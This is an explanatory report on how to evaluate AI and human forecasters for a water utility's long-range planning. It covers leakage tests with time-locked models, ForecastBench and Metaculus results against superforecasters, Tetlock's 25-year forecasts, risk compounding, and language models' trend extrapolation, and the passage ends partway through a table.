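Both teams measured how surprising their models found later events. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole sentence. The less probable the sentence, the more surprising it is:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the sentence) ÷ (length of the sentence in bytes)

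In plain English text, each character is one byte. A sentence of 100 characters with a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁰ therefore scores 1.2 bits per byte. Dividing by length lets researchers compare sentences of different lengths.

Levine and colleagues tested talkie on nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. Average surprise rose after the model's 1930 cutoff, most sharply for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. TypewriterLM's surprise was also higher for events after its cutoff. Llama 3.1, a modern model, showed no rise on the same events, which suggests that the later descriptions were not simply harder to predict as English.

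These results are good evidence that the cutoffs mostly hold, but weak evidence about forecasting skill. A model from 1930 could give a high probability to satellites by 1960, and the sentence "The Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first artificial satellite" would still score as very surprising because the name was unpredictable. "The president signs a trade treaty" would score as unsurprising in any decade, even if the model gave that particular treaty a low probability. The levelling off doesn't necessarily mean that talkie could forecast 2000 as well as 1970, since most of the vocabulary may already have been unfamiliar by 1970.

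A fairer test compares two outcomes described in nearly the same words. Suppose a model assigns "Parliament passed the water bill" four times the probability of "Parliament rejected the water bill", which makes it 2 bits less surprising in total. That implies an 80% chance of passing if those are the only outcomes, and researchers can calculate a Brier score for that forecast. The probability would still depend partly on how often each verb appears in old newspapers, so they would need to try several wordings.

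### Python and general relativity

Time-locked models can also be used to test for new ideas. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a set of problems in Python, a programming language from 1991, with a few example programs to learn from. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem. These models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, though the number rose slowly with model size. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to an example. For the best one, talkie was given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

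That is a real, if very small, step beyond the training text. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, which is whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Talkie cannot take this test, because physicists had been writing about the theory for 15 years by its cutoff. TypewriterLM's cutoff is early enough, but a model that recalls so little history would probably fail for lack of general ability, and its failure would not be evidence about larger models. A success would also be hard to interpret, unless the researchers could show that the training text did not include even one misdated physics journal.

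A convincing success would show that a model can develop a new theory from old evidence. However, a theory of gravity, like a proof, is easier to check than a forecast for 2050.

### Whether leaks improve economic forecasts

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, found that a model trained on later data often does worse on past events than one trained only on data from before those events. They studied models that forecast stock returns from past returns, with a separate version for each year. For every forecast date, they compared the version trained up to the previous December with three later versions, all given the same inputs.

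Among versions trained on US companies, the one matched to the forecast date predicted the US market better in 18 of 20 comparisons across models and horizons. Adding a year of data from before the forecast date reduced the average error by 0.7% of the error of a simple historical average. Adding the first year that ran past the forecast date increased the average error by 5.7%.

The arithmetic of squared errors explains how this is possible. If the matched forecast misses by e and the later version changes it by r, then:

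change in squared error = r² − 2er

Suppose the matched forecast is 3 points too low. Raising it by 2 points cuts the squared error by 8, while lowering it by 2 points adds 16. A change helps only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the original error. Later training changed the forecasts a great deal, but the changes were too weakly related to the errors.

Chen and colleagues suggest that patterns from later years may fit earlier markets less well, but this does not fully explain why one extra year should do so much harm. The developers trained each version separately, so other differences between the versions may also affect the comparison. When the training data covered companies worldwide, the typical effect on US forecasts became a small gain. These models took only numbers as input, so they could not have memorized headlines.

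Arunkumar and colleagues studied language models that read Federal Reserve documents. They first gave each model only a date and asked whether US economic growth was above 2% that quarter. Time-locked models that could not have known the answer did better than chance in some cases, apparently because growth was stronger in some periods than in others. Six of seven modern models did better than a time-locked model on the same questions, which is good evidence that they remembered which years had strong growth.

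The researchers then used the models' readings of the documents to help forecast growth. Any benefit from memory was at most a few percent of the typical error, and with only 50 quarters of data, the test could reliably detect only a benefit of about 9% or more. So a model can memorize outcomes without visibly improving its forecasts, though a small benefit may exist. *DatedGPT*, however, found that its models predicted share returns better when their training text covered the outcome.

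The utility should therefore not assume that a leak always raises the score, or subtract a standard amount to correct for it. The effect seems largest for questions like those of Li and colleagues, where the training text states the answer outright. A leak invalidates the test even if the score falls, because nobody could have had that model when the forecast would have been made.

### Testing the utility's adviser

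The utility can begin with questions that resolved after the adviser's training cutoff, such as whether nearby suppliers met their leakage targets or whether councils approved particular housing schemes. Someone who does not know the answers should choose the questions by a fixed rule, such as taking every scheme on a council's list for one month. The adviser should read only documents saved before each forecast date.

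Even if the utility tests the adviser on its own unpublished records, the adviser may have read about the drought that caused a low inflow. A quick check is to give the adviser only the year and the name of the region and ask whether inflow was above average. If the adviser does clearly better on a set of years than a time-locked model from before those years, the utility should not use them to measure skill.

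Comparing the adviser's scores on old and new questions gives a rough estimate of how many of the old answers it remembers. If it remembers an answer, it might score 0.01 on that question. If it scores 0.162 on all questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on those from after, it remembers (0.20 − 0.162) ÷ (0.20 − 0.01), or one fifth, of the older answers. The estimate assumes that both sets are equally hard, which might not be true if one set covers a run of unusually wet years.

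None of this tests the adviser over 34 years. A time-locked model could help, since researchers can ask a 1999 version of ChronoGPT about 2000, 2005 and 2020 and score all the answers now. ChronoGPT is small and weak, so its scores would reveal little about how accurate the adviser is. It would be more informative to see how fast the scores worsen as the forecasts reach further ahead, if the questions for each year were similar in kind and difficulty.

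## Reading a forecasting record

A supplier may tell the utility that an AI adviser forecasts as well as the best people do. By late 2026 there is good evidence for some claims of this kind. Whether that evidence is relevant to planning a reservoir depends on which questions the system answered, how far ahead it had to forecast, which people it was compared with, what information it had, and whether the utility would use the same system.

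### Two scoreboards

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. In July 2026, its operator, the Forecasting Research Institute, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy.

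Half of the test consists of dataset questions, which software generates from templates and regularly updated series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half is market questions from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because they often require judgement about one-off events. Looking up figures and past frequencies helps with dataset questions, and language models do this quickly. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July a system from Cassi AI became the first to rank above them on market questions. The system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them.

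The term "indistinguishable" is based on p-values. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference real, and all four are well above that threshold.

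A high p-value can also mean that there were too few questions. The superforecasters' market score is based on only 57 questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that their Brier score on those questions was 0.017 better than the market price's, with a margin of error of about the same size. A sample that barely separates superforecasters from the market cannot establish that superforecasters and an AI system are equal. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a similar caveat, and adds that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

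Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, with new human forecasts each season. A team of ten professional forecasters, or Pros, answers the same questions as a team of the ten best bots, which Metaculus picks by their scores on other questions. For a yes-or-no question, the score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ Pros' probability for what happened)

In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, roughly what they would get by giving 49% to outcomes to which the Pros gave 60%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they averaged −0.26 in summer 2026, which corresponds to 59.8% against 60%. With a gap that small, the two-sided p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gap could be about 6 points in either direction. A gap of that size is equivalent to the bots giving 56% or 64% where the Pros give 60%.

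The bots improved greatly over that year, but the result applies only to the best of them. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot. In the spring season, the best bot running a general model with Metaculus's standard prompt came 18th of 173, according to Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026). *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems. If the utility's adviser is a general model with a search tool, the utility should not expect it to match Cassi's record.

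Open tournaments show a similar pattern, though their results are noisier. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, and an AI from the company Preseen took third. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such placings to exhibition results. De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, but has since changed that view.

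### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected to the July announcement in *Not So Fast*, pointing out that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores come from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work.

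Newer AI systems have not answered the same questions as the superforecasters, so ForecastBench compares each forecaster with the market. For market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price from the forecaster's score. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Cassi's system later had a difference of −0.0220 on other questions. This method would mislead if the market were easier to beat on one set of questions than on the other. Dominus found that the average entrant does better relative to the market where the market is least certain, but correcting for the mix of questions changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006. A change in the markets would be harder to correct for. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, matching the superforecasters' lead takes more skill now.

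The Metaculus results are the best evidence against both objections. The Pros make new forecasts every season. In the spring the bots came close to them, even though the Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the human forecasts. Good Judgment supported its case with the Pros' large leads in earlier Metaculus seasons, but the two seasons of 2026 have removed most of that support. ForecastBench's human baseline also has some of the benefit of group forecasting, since it is the median of 39 people's forecasts, and combining forecasts cancels many individual errors.

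Another objection is that a system could score well on ForecastBench by repeating market prices. For each market question, the benchmark shows entrants the price as it stood ten days before forecasts are due. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding by the institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus measured how much the price is worth. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without it, and reports results on an index:

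index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50. The baseline models did hardly better without the price, scoring 51.5, but scored 68.1 when they saw it. If they had submitted that price unchanged, they would have scored 70.9, so on average their reasoning made the forecasts worse.

Of 527 entrants with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because some of the 527 will look good by luck. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that the correction shouldn't apply to these two because other people had singled them out beforehand.

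Dominus overstates the result by describing the 442 as doing worse than the price they were given. The test compared them with the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate. Against the older price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than copying that price would have, and the other 69 scored better. The copying objection shows that a high market score can reflect very little independent forecasting. It does not show that people had an unfair disadvantage, because the superforecasters saw the price too and some of them referred to it in their reasoning.

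The utility's engineers should apply the same check. If they show the adviser the snowpack model's forecast and the adviser then predicts inflow well, they should work out what the snowpack model would have scored alone before crediting the adviser.

Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions. The test used questions that had already been resolved, with controls against leaks. The AI system relied heavily on the market and matched it, while superforecasters have beaten the market on such decisions. For example, the superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a rate cut in September 2025, when the market-implied probability was in the low 90s. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because moving from 92% to 100% on an event that happens improves the squared error by only 0.0064. If the cut had not come, the 100% forecast would have scored 1, the worst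 possible.

The evidence suggests that the best AI systems forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on short-range questions. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would provide a more recent baseline but would not remove the effect of forecasters working alone unless the format changes.

### What the scoreboards leave out

Both scoreboards rely on questions that resolve fairly soon. Metaculus's spring questions all resolved within about five months. ForecastBench includes questions with longer horizons, but of the 90 market questions that the superforecasters answered in July 2024, 33 still had no result two years later and so can't be scored yet. Questions with later dates are more likely to be among those 33. Many of the others were nearly settled when forecasters saw them, since half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices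 within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

The scoreboards contain no information about whether AI systems forecast well or badly over decades. The utility can reasonably take them as support for using a good system to forecast next winter's restrictions or a vote due in the spring, but they should not affect its confidence in a forecast for 2060.

In a tournament, somebody else also writes the questions, so the scores don't measure whether a forecaster notices things the questions leave out. A forecaster could have perfect scores on snowpack and inflow in the years before farmers upstream began to take water. If no question mentioned abstraction licences, noticing them would have scored no points, even though it would have been more useful to the utility than all the scored forecasts. The same would be true of noticing a pollutant that nobody had identified before.

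Even a good probability for the right question may not be enough to guide a decision. De Neufville writes that decision makers struggle to use the probability of a single outcome because they also need to know why it is likely and what would make it more or less so. Alexander writes that AI forecasters have yet to prove themselves on some kinds of questions, including conditional ones (what happens if we build?) and those about AI progress.

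### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Forecasts from decades ago can now be checked against what happened, so they might supply the missing record. Luke Muehlhauser searched for such a record for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and found little to learn from. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* explains why.

Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. A 1964 forecast that "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988" doesn't define "reliable". Anyone can check a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. But even a precise forecast can be hard to grade if the data are missing. In 1980, one forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Later researchers found two sources, both with figures for other years, so they had to estimate the number for 2000.

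Most forecasters also left out how confident they were, which makes it impossible to check their calibration. Few studies recorded what a simple method would have predicted, so nobody can tell whether the correct forecasts were difficult or obvious. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since usually nobody planned to check. When one group did better, the studies rarely show why. Even a sound record may not apply to a different organisation asking different questions.

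The utility can spare its successors most of this trouble by recording forecasts that a stranger could grade. "Droughts will become more frequent" is useless as a record. A better entry, using the figure from the earlier inflow example, is "There is a 13% chance that yearly inflow at the present gauge will be below 80 units in at least five of the 34 years to 2060." The utility should write the result of a simple method beside it. For example, if the average were still 100, the chance would be about 0.1%. A single forecast cannot establish anyone's skill, but a plan contains dozens that can be judged together.

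### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Muehlhauser thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research came closest to avoiding these problems, and noted that most of its 25-year forecasts would be ready to grade by 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues have now graded some of them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other actors would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, through secession, force or negotiation. The researchers chose cases where change was plausible but slow. Four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group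 as experts on borders. The others were well-educated generalists.

The table gives Brier scores. The simple method gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases that changed. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the method is harder to beat than it looks.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons:** share that changed | 2% | 10% | 12% |
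| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Simple method | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Borders:** share that changed | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Simple method | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

All these scores are low because most of the events did not happen, so comparing them with 0.25 would make every forecaster look better than they were. The useful comparison is with the simple method. At 25 years, the proliferation experts' error was half the simple method's. They had given an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that did not, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. Expertise made no difference on borders. Both groups' errors were about a third smaller than the simple method's at five years, but only about an eighth smaller at 25.

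The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to choose from a scale with steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all the answers were zero. These conditions probably hurt accuracy, which makes the experts' result more impressive. The larger weakness is the small number of events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared nuclear weapons in the period. Pakistan and North Korea appeared in both rounds, so there were five positive cases out of 42. If North Korea's government had collapsed in 2000, the experts' lead might look quite different.

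### Radical Sceptics and Moderate Meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues place their results between two schools of thought. One school, the Radical Sceptics, holds that long-range forecasting of world politics is futile. In their view, small events can push history onto a new course, and our measurements are too crude to detect those events, let alone predict them. They add that nobody can then tell whether other forces will bring history back or drive it further away. They therefore attribute any apparent success at forecasting 25 years ahead to luck. They also worry about the harm done when leaders are falsely reassured that someone can foresee the distant future.

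Moderate Meliorists accept that long-range forecasts often fail but deny that they must. They think social systems are less sensitive to small events than Sceptics suppose, because many forces push those systems back towards stability. This creates pockets of predictability that last until a shock ends them, and some shocks are partly predictable too. On this view, how far ahead anyone can forecast depends on the subject, the period and the forecaster. Meliorists add that giving no weight to a good track record amounts to being certain that some break has made the past uninformative.

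Each school can explain away the findings it dislikes. Sceptics say that Tetlock and colleagues picked easy questions in a quiet period, and the researchers concede this. Meliorists say that experts had little advantage on border changes because the science of secession is less developed than nuclear engineering. To end the stalemate, the researchers propose that both sides design studies together and state beforehand how large an advantage they expect experts to have. For forecasts beyond five years, a Sceptic might expect an effect of zero, give or take 0.1, and a Meliorist 0.2, give or take 0.15. The proliferation experts' effect was 0.4, which is extreme by the Sceptic's estimate but not by the Meliorist's. The effect on border questions was close to zero, as the Sceptic would expect.

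The study is strong evidence against the claim that long-range skill is impossible on every subject, but much weaker evidence that such skill is common. The proliferation experts had an unusually predictable subject, because a bomb requires a weapons programme that takes years and that outsiders can often detect. Some of a utility's questions are similar. A new city or a neighbouring supplier's dam also takes years of visible preparation, so an expert's view of what will exist in 15 years may deserve weight. Predicting the water law of 2050 seems more like predicting border changes, on which experts did no better than well-read outsiders.

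Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the growth in error and extended them. On borders, the curve reaches the error of always answering 50% shortly after 50 years, while the curve for proliferation experts stays well below that level even at 100 years. These curves assume that errors will keep growing as they did from 1988 to 2022, so they are long-range forecasts from past data, not measurements.

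A track record is least informative about rare disasters. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the generalists put it at 13%. None were used, so the experts scored better. If any had been used before 2007, the experts would have scored worse than the generalists, 0.85 against 0.73 over the two periods. A single outcome is not enough to tell which group estimated the risk better.

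### How a yearly risk adds up

Forecasters often start from the risk in one year and have to convert it to a longer period. If an event has the same probability f every year, and the years are independent, then:

probability of at least one event in T years = 1 − (1 − f)^T

The term (1 − f)^T is the chance that the event does not happen in any of the T years. For a risk of 1% a year over a century, it is 0.99^100, or 36.6%, so the chance of at least one event is 63.4%. Adding up the yearly risks would overstate this chance as 100%, and using the yearly 1% for the whole century would greatly understate it.

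People's long-range estimates tend to be lower than the formula gives. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance over five years should give it 36% over ten and 67% over 25, if the risk is steady. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who started at 10% or more gave lower long-range figures than their starting estimates implied. The utility can check its adviser for the same mistake by asking about all three periods separately. If the answers are 20%, 22% and 25%, at least one is wrong unless the adviser can name something that will make the risk fall.

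The formula assumes that someone knows f. Suppose the utility has one main pipeline, which has never failed. One engineer thinks the risk of failure is 0.1% a year and another thinks it is 1.9%, and the utility considers them equally likely to be right. For next year the average is 1%, the same as a known risk of 1%. Over longer periods the two cases diverge:

| Period | Known 1% a year | Equal chance of 0.1% or 1.9% | If 0.1% is right | If 1.9% is right |
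|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 9.2% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| 34 years | 28.9% | 25.6% | 3.3% | 47.9% |
| 100 years | 63.4% | 47.4% | 9.5% | 85.3% |

Over a century, doubt about the rate lowers the chance of at least one failure from 63% to 47%. The pipeline is no safer, because the expected number of failures is one in both cases, but failures are more likely to cluster when the rate is uncertain. If the rate is 1.9%, the pipeline will probably fail at least once in the century and quite possibly several times, while at 0.1% it probably won't fail at all. The same clustering explains the earlier example of dry years, but there doubt raised the probability because the question was about five or more events.

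Doubt about the failure rate matters more over longer horizons. The two engineers' answers differ by 1.8 percentage points for next year, which would hardly change any decision, but by 76 points for a century. Extending the period also adds risk only if the earlier years pass without a failure, and each such year makes the low rate more plausible. A forecaster who is unsure of the rate should therefore expect to estimate a lower yearly risk after a long period without a failure than they do today.

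The 1997 forecasts of nuclear war may show this effect. The generalists' average of 13% over ten years works out to a steady risk of 1.4% a year, but their average of 42% over a century works out to only 0.5%. They may have failed to compound the risk, but averaging the forecasts of people who disagree about the rate would produce the same pattern even if each had done the arithmetic correctly.

The utility's own history only partly settles the engineers' dispute. The chance of sixty years without a failure is 94% if the failure rate is 0.1% a year, and 32% if it is 1.9%. If the engineers had not already allowed for that history, it shifts the odds from even to about three to one for the lower rate, and the chance of a failure by 2060 falls from 26% to about 15%. But neither engineer would accept 15%, because the lower rate implies a 3% chance and the higher rate 48%. The utility might build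 a second pipeline at 48% but not at 3%.

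## Deciding how far to extend a trend

The yearly risk of a pipeline failure may stay about the same for decades, but growth eventually reaches a limit. A forecaster who extends a growth trend has to judge where that limit is, and the early data usually contain little evidence about it.

### Why early growth does not reveal its ceiling

Many quantities follow an S-shaped curve. They grow by a nearly constant percentage at first, then more slowly as they approach a ceiling. Examples include the total number of people infected in an epidemic and the number of homes in a district with limited land. If a quantity starts at 1, grows at rate 0.5 a step and has a ceiling of K, the standard curve puts its value after t steps at:

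K / (1 + (K − 1) × e^(−0.5t))

| Step | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52 | 54 | 55 |
| 12 | 288 | 388 | 403 |
| 20 | 957 | 6,878 | 22,026 |

At step 8, the two curves with ceilings differ by about 5%, which an ordinary counting error could hide. By step 20, one is seven times the other. The growth rate is 0.5 × (1 − value/K), where K is the ceiling, so a quantity at 5% of its ceiling grows only 5% more slowly than it would without one. Even a better model can't determine the ceiling from the first eight numbers alone. That requires information from outside the series, such as how many people could catch the disease.

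People extended trends too far long before language models existed. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, recalls Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which warned of a population explosion and forecast that the world would run out of food in the 1970s.

### Capable models and long horizons

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested whether more capable language models extend growth more wisely. They used Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilizations found cities, build up treasuries and fight wars. Computer players played each game to turn 60. The researchers then gave language models a written report of the game and asked them to forecast later values of quantities such as treasury and population, giving five percentiles from the 10th to the 90th for each.

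*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) compared the accuracy of 28 models with their rank on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable of any two models was always more accurate, and −1 that it was always less accurate. The correlation was +0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and −0.42 (95% range −0.72 to −0.02) for forecasts 210 turns ahead. Misreading the reports doesn't explain the long-range errors, since nine of the models made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself.

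The failure was in the upper tail of forecasts for quantities that can fall. For treasury, territory, population and number of cities, the more capable models' 90th percentiles went from better than other models' at the shortest horizon (+0.78) to worse at the longest (−0.57). Their 10th percentiles showed no such change. At the longest horizon, the overall correlation was negative for all four quantities, though only the treasury result was significant by itself. It was positive for the number of technologies, which cannot fall in the game, and for the overall score.

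To isolate the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission. The models received 60 days of rising, unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. In a control where the numbers rose in a straight line before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61. It was also positive when the drop was permanent, so a crash alone does not cause the negative correlation. The researchers did not test growth that kept accelerating, where bolder extrapolation would presumably have helped.

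Another comparison covered two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Both greater size and this training made the long-range epidemic forecasts worse. After it, the larger model's average error was about 10⁵⁴ infections, in simulated populations of at most a million people. A few runaway forecasts produced that average, but the median error was also 34 times what it was before the training.

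The pattern reappeared in most of the real data:

| Data | How far ahead | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas, from the end of 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
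| Influenza in US regions, recent seasons | Several horizons | +0.14 |
| Explosive influenza epidemics, 1919–1951 | Several horizons | +0.22 |

Chance could easily explain both influenza results, and the older epidemics involved only seven models. The null result is still informative because Merrill and colleagues specified the conditions for the reversal before testing either disease. Influenza grows less explosively than measles, so they take the null result as evidence that the reversal depends on the shape of the growth rather than on whether the data describe a disease.

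### What a single threshold hides

The models that did worse in the games did better on yes-or-no questions about the same games, with a correlation of +0.45. The difference comes from the scoring. Suppose two advisers forecast how much water a growing district will use in 2045, and the true figure turns out to be 12 units:

| Possible use | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 20% | 10% |
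| 14 units | 80% | 60% |
| 200 units | 0% | 30% |

If the utility had asked only whether use would exceed 10 units, A would have answered 80% and B 90%. B has the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.04. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) repeats this calculation at every possible threshold z and adds up the results:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − O(z))² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at or below z, and O(z) is 1 if it was and 0 otherwise. For every threshold between 14 and 200 units, B gives a 30% chance of exceeding it, which adds 0.3² × 186, or 16.7, to its score. The totals are 1.4 for A and 18.4 for B, so B's score is about 13 times worse.

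Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal when they scored identical forecasts in both ways. For the four quantities that can fall, capability correlated at −0.51 with accuracy on CRPS and at +0.50 with accuracy on the Brier score at a single threshold. Both scores are valid, but they suit different decisions. A utility that will build a second treatment plant if use exceeds 10 units can rely on the Brier score at 10, but one choosing the size of the plant needs CRPS.

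CRPS can also let a few forecasts outweigh all the others. When researchers calculate it from percentiles, the penalty for a predicted 90th percentile is 0.9 per unit below the outcome and 0.1 per unit above it. If nine of these predictions are 500 cases too low and one is 100,000 too high, the nine together add 4,050 to the total penalty and the one adds 10,000.

Something similar probably happened with measles. Outcomes should fall below a forecast's 90th percentile 90% of the time, but they did so only 61% of the time in the games and 21% for measles at 16 weeks. Most upper percentiles for measles were therefore too low, and the more capable models came closer to 90%. Merrill and colleagues blame upper percentiles that were too high in ordinary seasons, but the measles figures fit better with a minority of enormous overshoots. A planner could catch many of these by comparing the forecast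 with the state's population.

### How far naming the subject helped

Those tests on epidemics and prices gave the model bare numbers. Telling it what the numbers measured worked well for COVID-19, where the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39 when the model was given the country and start date. For house prices, the correlation rose from clearly negative to above zero. For measles at 20 weeks, one sentence identifying a communicable disease raised it from −0.50 to −0.08. Naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation. A general warning that the trend "may or may not continue" helped somewhat with house prices but not with COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

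When Merrill and colleagues asked four models what had been happening in each country, 46 of the 48 answers correctly identified the crisis, so ignorance of history does not explain the hyperinflation result. While forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them, but it still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high. If the utility's adviser mentions a possible limit in its explanation, the utility still has to check whether the forecast allows for it.

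### Limits of the study and a later test

Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the growth had stopped, so those results do not measure how often models fail in normal use. They did not choose the measles seasons by severity, but every measles series began shortly before a seasonal peak. They also tested few models, and without the three from Mistral, the measles correlation at 16 weeks weakens from −0.40 to −0.20 and could be due to chance.

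Another limit is that most models ran at their lowest reasoning setting in the epidemic and price experiments. As a partial check, the researchers reran three capable models on 300 measles series with more reasoning, and the errors at 16 and 20 weeks barely changed. In the games, the 11 models that reasoned by default had a correlation of −0.56 at the longest horizon, compared with −0.42 for the whole group. Lack of reasoning is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of these results, but the full set of experiments still needs to be rerun with more reasoning.

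*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, November 2026) is a larger test by the same team. It covered 24 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, again at low reasoning settings. The team continued each game 1,000 times from turn 60, so they could compare each forecast with a range of outcomes instead of a single one. This time the more capable models forecast quantities better at every horizon, with an overall correlation of +0.59. That includes the longest horizon, 150 turns, where the earlier study had found a correlation of −0.36. The newer models, the different questions and the repeated games could each explain the change. The utility shouldn't choose a weaker adviser because of the May study.

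The models' upper estimates were still too low. At 150 turns, 56% of outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentiles, when at most 25% should have. For measles at 20 weeks, 82% did. A simple method that added the changes seen in other games to the current value predicted quantities in the games better than any model did, but the models had not seen those other games.

Lee and colleagues also ran an epidemic simulation in which the report included the disease's parameters. More capable models did better there too (+0.75), but only 7 of the 24 beat a standard epidemic calculation that used only the report. This is good evidence for calculating from a known mechanism, where there is one, before asking a language model to continue the curve.

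### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and subject experts, to forecast long-term risks. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, both groups had underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. In September, OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes.

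Many forecasts of AI progress have been too low, which matters more than a single miss would. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists several. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. Todd's own forecast was a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

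Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether AI would keep up the faster progress that began in 2024 or return to its earlier pace. Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the two, but the faster pace continued. Todd also assumed that a rise from 2% to 4% would be followed by one from 10% to 12%, although steady doubling would have taken the score from 10% to 20%. Forecasters cannot assume doubling once a score passes 50%, because the maximum is 100%.

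The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast developments in 2025:

| Figure for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
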